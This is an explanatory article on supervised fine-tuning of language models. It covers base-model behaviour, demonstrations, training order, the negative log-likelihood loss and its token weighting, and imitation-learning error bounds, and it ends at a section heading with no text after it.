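# Supervised Fine-Tuning as an Alignment Step for Large Language Models

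## What is supervised fine-tuning, and when is it used?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model that has already been trained on a large body of general text. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response they want the model to give, and train the model to make those responses more probable. This is usually the first step in turning a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Many researchers call it instruction tuning or instruction fine-tuning. SFT is part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after its initial training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

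### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the response is generated one token at a time. Pretraining trains the model to make these predictions on text from the web, books and code. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A model that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant is called a base model.

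A base model is trained only to continue documents, so it continues a question as if it were the opening of one. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gave an example from GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on the web might well come from a list of exercises and be followed by another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

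A base model may well be able to produce the right answer to a question before fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a deadline in an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same Llama model, stopped after two sentences that named Bush and gave his dates in office.

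A base model can be prompted to answer questions without further training. If a user writes out a few questions with their answers and puts the real question last, the most likely continuation is an answer. Early users of GPT-3 relied on prompts like this. Lambert notes that developers now choose their training text more carefully and add a phase of more selective data towards the end of pretraining, so a current base model may respond more like an assistant than GPT-3 did. But a product for the general public can't depend on every user knowing how to write a question as the start of a document for the model to continue.

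### A demonstration, and what training on it changes

Each example in SFT data, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. In a sample from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." The response is a haiku in which the goldfish "finds a sunrise in each wave". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the haiku becomes a little more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same kind of prediction on different text.

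Developers hope that training on thousands of prompt-response pairs will change the model's behaviour on prompts that are not in the data, so that it answers a request for a poem with a poem and a request for a summary with a summary. The pairs also teach some basic lessons, such as that the text after a request is a reply to it. They show where a reply ends, since each response finishes with a special end token. A model that learns to produce this token at the right moment will stop there instead of continuing into unrelated text.

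The pairs also establish a format for conversations. A base model takes a plain string of text, but an assistant has to distinguish the user's words from its own. Developers therefore wrap every conversation in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. All the later stages of post-training rely on this formatting too, as the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in Lambert's textbook explains. After SFT, the marker that opens the assistant's turn makes an answer in the assistant's manner the most probable continuation.

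Researchers often call a model in this setting a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A base model is also a policy, but it makes a poor assistant because it gives much of its probability to continuations the user didn't ask for. SFT shifts probability towards responses like those in the demonstrations.

### The usual order of training

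The textbook sequence has four stages.

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict general text, and most of its knowledge and fluency come from this stage. The result is the base model.
2. SFT trains the base model on demonstrations, so that it answers in the format and manner of an assistant.
3. Preference optimisation uses judgements that one response is better than another. A person or another model compares responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable.
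4. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts according to the scores they receive. In this last stage the tasks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open projects from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, that follow this order exactly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern before the fourth stage was introduced, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, first on demonstrations and then on human comparisons of its outputs.

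Few developers now go through the list just once, in order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they typically alternate between post-training techniques and rounds of testing until the model meets their specifications. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar process for training on human feedback, in which production teams keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the scoring models.

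The order of SFT and RL can also vary. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT, to produce R1-Zero. It then heavily filtered R1-Zero's outputs and used more than 100,000 of them as demonstrations for SFT on the base model. After a long stage of RL, DeepSeek selected about 800,000 of the resulting model's outputs for a second round of SFT, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with more RL. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason through RL alone, which is sometimes taken as evidence that SFT is dispensable, but DeepSeek still used SFT twice to build R1.

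By 2026 many training recipes had split into branches. In Xiaomi's recipe for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, a general round of SFT produces a shared starting point. Copies of this model then become specialists, each through further SFT and extensive RL in its own field. A final stage merges the specialists' skills into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the responses and the specialists supply a target for each token. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, but notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method.

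Preference optimisation has the least settled place of the four. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result, and go straight from instruction training to RL. Others keep it for work that no program can check. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs a preference-based stage after several others, partly because no earlier stage checks whether the finished answer is harmful or incoherent.

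SFT has remained an early step in post-training, even as effort has shifted to other stages. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert, who reproduces the estimate, attributes the growth in post-training mainly to RL. A modern SFT stage is large by 2022 standards but probably still uses a modest share of total compute.

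### Who the teacher is

The person or model that writes the responses is usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly likens SFT to a student learning under a teacher's guidance.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts. The contractors wrote demonstrations of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the resulting SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. Many of these prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. At first there were no such customers, and people seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the prompts as well. They made up some freely, aiming for variety, and based others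 on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service.

Writing good answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers soon began using language models to generate them. In a method called Self-Instruct, researchers started with a small set of instructions written by people and used GPT-3 to generate many more, along with the responses. Yang and colleagues describe how open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna built on this approach. By 2024 the practice was routine. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million demonstrations, and by Lambert's account most of them were synthetic, drawn from stronger or larger models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and finds that researchers were moving from data obtained through companies'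 paid interfaces to data from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own best responses. The standard procedure is rejection sampling, in which the current model writes many responses to each prompt and the developers score them, keep the best and run ordinary SFT on those. The score may come from a model trained to predict human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from checking the answer. DeepSeek produced its 800,000 samples this way, and Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 as another model with such a stage. Although the model could already produce these responses, training on them helps because the selection removes the worse ones. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten is trained only on the successful attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat it.

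Human judgement still shapes the training data when a model writes the responses. People choose the prompts, the teacher model and the filtering rule, and the teacher's style derives partly from demonstrations and comparisons that people supplied earlier. But this influence is much less direct than when people write the responses themselves. OpenAI could give its 40 contractors written guidance and discuss specific examples with them, whereas no one reads a million synthetic responses one by one.

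### Alignment and capability

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend. Ouyang and colleagues include both explicit intentions, such as following the instruction in the prompt, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. This is a narrower aim than making a model good. They say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Developers and users may also want different things. When a user asks for help with a crime, training the model on a polite refusal aligns it with the developer's intention rather than the user's.

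Capability is separate from alignment and concerns what a model is able to do at all. The Llama base model that named Bush and then rambled was able to answer but lacked the desired behaviour, so more capability alone would not have stopped the rambling. A model could also attempt every proof politely and earnestly but get them all wrong, and more alignment would not help with that.

SFT is used to teach models both skills and values, often in a single run. The SFT mixture for Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses in its experiments, contains 2.15 million conversations on safety, science and mathematics, general chat and instruction-following. About 150,000 of them, or 7%, are safety examples. Some developers separate the two purposes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats safety SFT as a separate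 variety, in which the data consist only of refusals and examples filtered by category of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates SFT with further training on a large collection of radiological images, which develops skill in one field and has little to do with values.

The training procedure is the same in all these cases. Whether the demonstration is a refusal or a worked chemistry problem, training on it makes similar responses more likely. A single demonstration can also teach both knowledge and behavior, since a careful answer to a medical question shows medical knowledge and a way of treating the person who asked. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that improves after SFT has gained an ability or begun to use one it already had.

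## What does the likelihood objective ask of the model?

SFT minimizes the same loss function for every demonstration, whether it is a refusal, a haiku or a chemistry solution. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the demonstrated response. It depends only on the demonstration and the model's current probabilities, so it doesn't measure how good the response is.

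### From probabilities to a loss

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of a whole response:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the response, $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The product of several hundred probabilities is a minuscule number. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss has one term per token:

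$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the demonstrated response consists of three tokens: "It's", "Canberra" and the end token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. Two thirds of the loss comes from "Canberra", the token with the lowest probability. The loss would be zero if every token had a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero.

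The third term depends on what the model predicts after "It's Canberra", although this model would usually have written something other than "Canberra" at the second position. Training always supplies the teacher's earlier tokens instead of the model's own, which is called teacher forcing. This reduces the compute SFT needs because the model doesn't have to generate anything. The whole response is already available, and causal masking stops each prediction from using later tokens, so all the predictions can be computed in one pass. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes, and errors can build up over a response.

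### The push on a single token

Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each score rose slightly, and training moves the scores the opposite way. For token $i$ at a position where the teacher wrote token $y$, the gradient is

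$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

where $z_i$ is the score and the last term equals 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. The gradient is simply the model's prediction minus the target. At the second position of the example, suppose the model had favoured "Sydney". The table shows what happens if a single step changes each score by the full size of its gradient.

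| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| All others together | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

A gradient step taken directly on the scores would raise the score of the teacher's token and lower every other token's score in proportion to its probability. A real training step is smaller and changes the parameters, which all predictions share, so it changes the scores only indirectly.

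This arithmetic works well when the alternatives are wrong. But at the first position, "The" might have had a probability of 0.3 as the opening of "The capital is Canberra", which is an equally good answer. The loss pushes its score down by 0.3, as it would for a token with the same probability that began a wrong answer. If the teacher had written "Sydney", the loss would have pushed "Canberra" down.

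### Which tokens count, and how much

Training conversations include the user's words as well as the assistant's, but developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss by setting their terms to zero. The prompt still affects training because the model predicts every response token from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for excluding prompt tokens from the loss: an assistant's job is to write replies, and loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. If a user asked for a 50-token summary of a 2,000-token article and the prompt were included in the loss, about 98% of the terms would come from the article.

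Still, zero may not be the best prompt weight for every dataset. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, tried a range of weights on data with short responses. Small weights, between 0.01 and 0.5, gave better results on multiple-choice questions and tasks with short answers, while weights near 1 did better on tasks with long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for both prompt and response tokens. It argues that a model that gets no training signal from prompts may struggle to understand unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses can make it overfit to common response patterns.

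The length of a response also affects how much it counts. Developers train on batches of demonstrations and usually average the loss over each batch. They can average over all response tokens at once, or within each response first and then across responses. If a batch has one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, the long answer carries 99% of the weight under the token average. Under the response average, each answer carries half, so a token in the short answer counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one.

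NVIDIA faced this choice with a model built for reasoning and agent work. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of SFT left the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA therefore split SFT into two stages, using the token average first to build strong reasoning and then the response average to stop long outputs from dominating. The model recovered on the damaged tasks and kept its reasoning ability. The second stage also added longer documents and used a smaller batch, so the change of average may not fully explain the recovery. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a compromise for training on very long inputs, which weights each example in proportion to the square root of its number of response tokens. In the batch above, that would give the long answer 91% of the weight.

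Training software can accidentally change how the loss is averaged. When a batch is too big for memory, the code splits it into smaller pieces. A common bug averages the loss within each piece and then averages the results, so a piece with few response tokens counts as much as one with many. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the bug to pretraining code, where it is harmless because every piece holds the same number of tokens. Fixing it brought a measurable improvement. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar averaging problem, which its developers found after noticing that their SFT models lagged behind models trained with other software. They switched to summing the loss instead of averaging it.

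### Matching an inconsistent teacher

A teacher may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, especially if "the teacher" is a pool of 40 contractors. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. With enough demonstrations, the average loss on a prompt approaches its expected value under $q$. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the standard way of splitting that value in two:

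$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

Adding the two sums on the right confirms this, because the terms with $\log q$ cancel and leave the expected loss. The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student can't change it. The other term is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Minimising the expected loss therefore means minimising this divergence, and a model that could represent any distribution would copy the teacher's exactly.

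Suppose the contractors disagree about a borderline request, so that 70% of the demonstrations refuse it and 30% comply. For simplicity, we treat all refusals as one response and all compliant answers as another. The table gives the expected loss and the KL divergence in both directions for several possible students.

| Student's probability of refusing | Expected loss | KL, teacher to student | KL, student to teacher |
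|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |

If 70% of the contractors refused a request and the rest answered it, the student with the lowest loss also refuses 70% of the time. A user who sends the request ten times can expect about seven refusals and three answers. The student would reproduce this split even if every expert would agree on reflection about which response was right, because the loss does not measure which response is better. Always picking the student's most probable response would make it consistent, but it would then follow the majority of the contractors, who may be wrong.

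Developers can deal with the disagreement before training. For its safety data, NVIDIA first assigned each prompt a type of response, such as a refusal with a brief explanation, a referral to a helpline, or an answer to the harmless part of the request. It then generated responses of that type. When the responses all follow one rule, the model has a single behaviour to copy, and the quality of that behaviour depends on the rule. Where disagreement remains, the model will also learn to use any feature of the prompt that predicts which kind of contractor answered it. For example, if lenient contractors answered most of the French prompts, the best-fitting model would be more lenient in French.

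The last row of the table shows why the direction of the divergence matters. SFT uses the teacher-to-student divergence, which is infinite if the student rules out something the teacher sometimes does. In the opposite direction, the divergence for a student that always refuses is only 0.36. If a student instead puts 10% of its probability on responses the teacher would never give and divides the rest correctly, the teacher-to-student divergence is only 0.11, while the student-to-teacher divergence is infinite. Under SFT, a student too limited to match its teacher exactly will therefore tend to cover everything the teacher does and also give some responses the teacher never would. The student-to-teacher divergence favours a narrower model that keeps to responses that are likely under the teacher. The penalty that holds a model near its starting point in later preference training, as Lambert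 writes it, puts the model in training first, so it corresponds to the student-to-teacher direction.

How closely the model matches the teacher also depends on how the loss is averaged. The derivation sums the loss over all the tokens of a response. If developers instead divide each response's loss by its length, the best-fitting model shifts towards short responses. Suppose 70% of the responses in the pool are refusals of 20 tokens and 30% are compliant answers of 400 tokens. The weights are then 0.7/20 for refusing and 0.3/400 for complying, so the best-fitting model refuses 98% of the time. A setting chosen to keep long outputs from dominating could in principle make a model much more inclined to refuse. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch has a milder effect of the same kind, because the number of tokens varies from batch to batch. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) shows that under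 this average, even a model trained on samples of its own output may drift, whereas with a summed loss the expected gradient would be zero. The distortion should be slight in large batches, where the number of tokens varies proportionally less.

### Responses that are not in the data

All predictions share the same parameters, so an update on one demonstration also changes the probabilities of responses the model never trained on. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how. Suppose the model takes one small step on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$. For a model that predicts a single label, the change in its predictions for some other input $x_o$ is approximately

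$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o) \, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $\eta$ is the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient from the Canberra example, the prediction minus the target. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the model, by comparing how their scores respond to changes in the parameters. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the fact that probabilities have to add up to one. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of the answer "4" for images of 9, since the two look alike. For language models the formula becomes a sum over tokens, and the similarity also depends on the responses.

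Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 demonstrations for several epochs, or passes through the data. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts: the demonstrated reply, paraphrases of it, worse answers to the same question, unrelated English sentences, and scrambled versions of the reply. One example prompt is "How do you cheat in poker?", and the demonstrated reply asks what the user means by cheating.

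- The demonstrated responses grew more probable throughout.
- Paraphrases, worse answers and even unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then fell. All of them are ordinary English, so they are similar enough to the demonstration for training to pull them up. As the model fits the demonstration, the gradient shrinks and so does this pull. The demonstration's growing share of the probability then pushes them down.
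- Scrambled sentences started out very improbable and fell from the beginning, since they have too little in common with the demonstration to benefit from it.
- Responses that belonged to other prompts in the training data kept rising. A reply about next month's game releases, for instance, could become a more probable answer to the poker question, because the model was also training directly on that reply in its own context.

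The results for worse answers show that SFT is a blunt way to discourage bad behaviour. Training on a good response made a less preferred one more probable for a while, and when the less preferred response eventually became less probable, good paraphrases were becoming less probable too. Misplaced answers also became more probable, which suggests that SFT could encourage a model to state falsehoods by borrowing a phrase or fact from an unrelated demonstration.

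The models in these experiments are small and were trained on the same data several times. The explanation also assumes that the relative influence of one example on another stays fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland checked in their own settings. Surprisingly, all the responses written by ChatGPT were very similar by the model's measure, however different their meanings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to study over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. If a harmless prompt is similar to a harmful one by the model's measure, training on a refusal of the harmful prompt will raise the probability of refusing both.

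### When the model already knows much

The logarithm makes training push hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This makes sense for a model trained from scratch, because a low probability usually means that the model has yet to learn something. A base model already knows a great deal, so a low-probability token in a demonstration may be new information, but it may also be the teacher's mistake or part of an unusual phrase. *Don't Force the Fit* reports that low-probability tokens in worked reasoning often reflect style or one particular way of writing a step, even though only the logic or the final answer has to be right.

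*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu et al., 2025) compares the usual loss, $-\log p$, with alternatives such as $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. The push on that token's score is $1-p$ with the usual loss and $p(1-p)$ with $-p$. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the two are nearly the same, at 0.1 and 0.09. For "Canberra", with a probability of 0.2, they are 0.8 and 0.16. At a probability of 0.01, they are 0.99 and about 0.01, so the $-p$ loss has almost no effect on that token's score.

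In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arrived at practically the same loss by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the ordinary loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. The gradient computation treats this multiplier as a constant, so the push becomes $p$ times $1-p$, the same as for $-p$. The change takes one line of code. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT makes excessively large updates on improbable responses, but the push from $-\log p$ on the scores never exceeds 1. The two losses differ instead in how they divide the training signal between probable and improbable tokens.

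Li and colleagues expected the better loss to depend on how much the base model already knew. As a rough measure, they took the average probability it gave to the demonstrated tokens before training. In the strong setting, mathematics, this was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the intermediate setting, medical reasoning, it was about 0.50. The weak setting used puzzles built from figfonts, which draw large letters out of ordinary typed characters, and the average there was about 0.01. Llama 3.1 8B went through all three, with these results in per cent:

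| Setting | Test | Base model | Trained with −log p | Trained with −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Average of five mathematics benchmarks | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Intermediate | Average of ten medical tests | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Weak | Puzzles answered exactly | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The contrast was sharper in other models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 20.2% to 22.7% with the usual loss and to 36.5% with $-p$. On the puzzles, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.2% with the usual loss and got none right with $-p$. Training with $-p$ also lowered a measure of how closely its puzzle answers resembled the correct ones, from 44.9 to 10.2. In the medical setting, the two losses gave results within two percentage points of each other for all four models.

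Further tests suggest that the improbable tokens cause the difference in mathematics. When Li and colleagues kept the logarithm but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2%, slightly more than with $-p$. In a separate experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter version did best when trained on only the 10% of tokens to which the base model already assigned the highest probability. Those tokens can add little new information, so most of the gain probably came from better use of existing knowledge.

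Wu and colleagues obtained very similar figures in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% before training, 23.6% after ordinary SFT and 37.2% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, ordinary SFT cut its score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 8.6%. The two studies used the same source of training problems, the same five benchmarks and several of the same models, so their agreement confirms the result in mathematics but does not show how far it extends. Li and colleagues found, however, that the advantage of $-p$ in mathematics widened as Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In general instruction tuning, the better loss changed from $-\log p$ to $-p$ between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

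This is a reason to check how much probability the base model assigns to a set of demonstrations before choosing a loss. It doesn't make $-p$ a better default, and NVIDIA kept the ordinary logarithm for Nemotron 3 Super. The experiments mostly measured correct answers, but much SFT is meant to change how a model behaves, and there the formulas give some reason for caution. With the contractors who refuse 70% of the time, the expected $-p$ loss is lowest for a model that always refuses, whereas the expected logarithmic loss is lowest for one that refuses 70% of the time. The $-p$ loss would also be slower to teach a new behaviour. If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the gradient that raises that probability is a hundredth as large under $-p$ as under the logarithm.

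## Why does copying a teacher token by token produce good whole responses?

During SFT, a model only predicts the next token of text that the teacher wrote, but users see complete responses that the model wrote by itself. Researchers in robotics and control encountered this gap between training and use long before language models existed, and much of the theory of SFT comes from their work.

### Behaviour cloning

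Imitation learning trains a system to act like an expert from recordings of what the expert did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each moment of a recording as a separate problem of predicting what the expert did from what the expert saw. An early example is the neural network Dean Pomerleau built in 1988 to drive a vehicle, which learned to choose a steering direction from a view of the road by copying examples of correct steering. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists helicopter flight, robot control and video games among the later applications, and treats text generation as another.

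For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. SFT is therefore a form of behaviour cloning, as *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out.

### How small errors could compound

Teacher forcing never shows a language model how to continue after a mistake of its own, a problem known as exposure bias. A network trained to steer from recordings of good driving has a similar problem. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If the network steers slightly wrong, it gets a view unlike those it trained on, steers worse and drifts further.

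Errors would add up even if one mistake did not lead to another. Suppose that at each token, whatever came before, a model has a 1% chance of a slip, meaning a token the teacher would not have written. The chance that a 200-token response contains no slip is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000, and reasoning models often write far more than that. Many slips are harmless, but some will be wrong digits or false claims.

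In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad things could get if mistakes do lead to more mistakes. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's chance of an error at each step when it follows the teacher's text, and $H$ the number of steps, which researchers call the horizon. The chance that the student has slipped by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$. In the worst case everything after the first slip is wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

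$$\epsilon(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 tokens, the bound is 20 wrong tokens. If errors didn't lead to more errors, it would be 0.2. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound. Ross and Bagnell also found a simple problem, with only three situations, in which behaviour cloning does this badly.

The classic remedy is the DAgger algorithm, which Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published in 2011. The student acts, and the expert then records the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The student trains on these corrections and tries again. In the driving example, the car drifts towards the verge and the expert supplies the steering that would bring it back.

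DAgger replaces the quadratic bound with one proportional to $\mu H \epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If errors are easy to correct, like an arithmetic slip that the next line can fix, $\mu$ is small and the total error grows only in proportion to length. If a single error can ruin everything, as when an assistant discloses someone's password and can't take it back, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again.

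DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training. OpenAI's 40 contractors would have had to annotate new responses token by token each time the model changed. In practice, models trained with ordinary SFT write long, coherent answers without such corrections, even though the quadratic bound suggests that long responses should suffer badly.

### The loss already covers the whole response

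Foster and colleagues found that the choice of loss explains much of why copying a teacher token by token produces good whole responses. The older analysis used the average number of wrong actions per step. SFT instead minimises the negative log-likelihood of the whole response.

If a teacher always gives the same 200-token answer and a student assigns each of those tokens a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01 per token. Summed over the response it is 2.01, which corresponds to a probability of 13%, the same figure as before. The training loss therefore already accounts for compounding, and a student with a low summed loss on a response is, by definition, likely to reproduce all of it without a slip. This also holds when the teacher's answers vary, because SFT then minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution over whole responses to the student's.

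That leaves the question of whether a good fit to the demonstrations carries over to new prompts. Foster and colleagues measure the fit with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over prompts and responses:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{x,y} \left(\sqrt{P(x,y)} - \sqrt{Q(x,y)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. Suppose training picks the policy with the lowest loss from a finite set $\Pi$, and the teacher's own policy belongs to that set. After $n$ independent demonstrations, a standard result on maximum likelihood says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

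$$D_H^2(P_{\text{student}}, P_{\text{teacher}}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the responses does not appear. To relate this distance to quality, suppose the teacher always answers a given prompt the same way, and let $R$ be the highest score a response can earn. The argument has three steps.

1. If student and teacher would choose the same token at every position, they earn the same score. The student's average score can therefore fall short by at most $R$ times the chance that the two disagree somewhere in a response.
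2. This chance is the same whether one follows the teacher's responses or the student's. Up to the first disagreement the two texts are identical, so it makes no difference who is writing.
3. The chance of a disagreement is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

Step 2 is where the older analysis paid its extra factor of $H$, because it moved from the teacher's situations to the student's one token at a time. Writing $J$ for the average score, the steps together give

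$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}} \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound does not depend on length if the score has a fixed range, as when a grader marks the final answer right or wrong, and the student uses the same parameters at every position, as transformer language models do. If every token earned its own point, $R$ would equal $H$ and the shortfall could grow in proportion to length, which is still much slower than growing with its square. If each position had separate parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with length.

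A teacher that varies its answers is harder to copy. This is the more realistic case for SFT, since answers vary across a pool of contractors and across random samples from a model. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. It still doesn't depend on response length if the score has a fixed range.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on these rates in general, even one that can query the teacher about the student's own attempts. The bounds describe how error scales, but they are of little use for calculating a real model's error, because billions of parameters can express an enormous number of policies.

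Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably worse in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. Imitation did get worse with length in a small language task, where the model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this decline to the more complex network needed to represent the expert on longer strings.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

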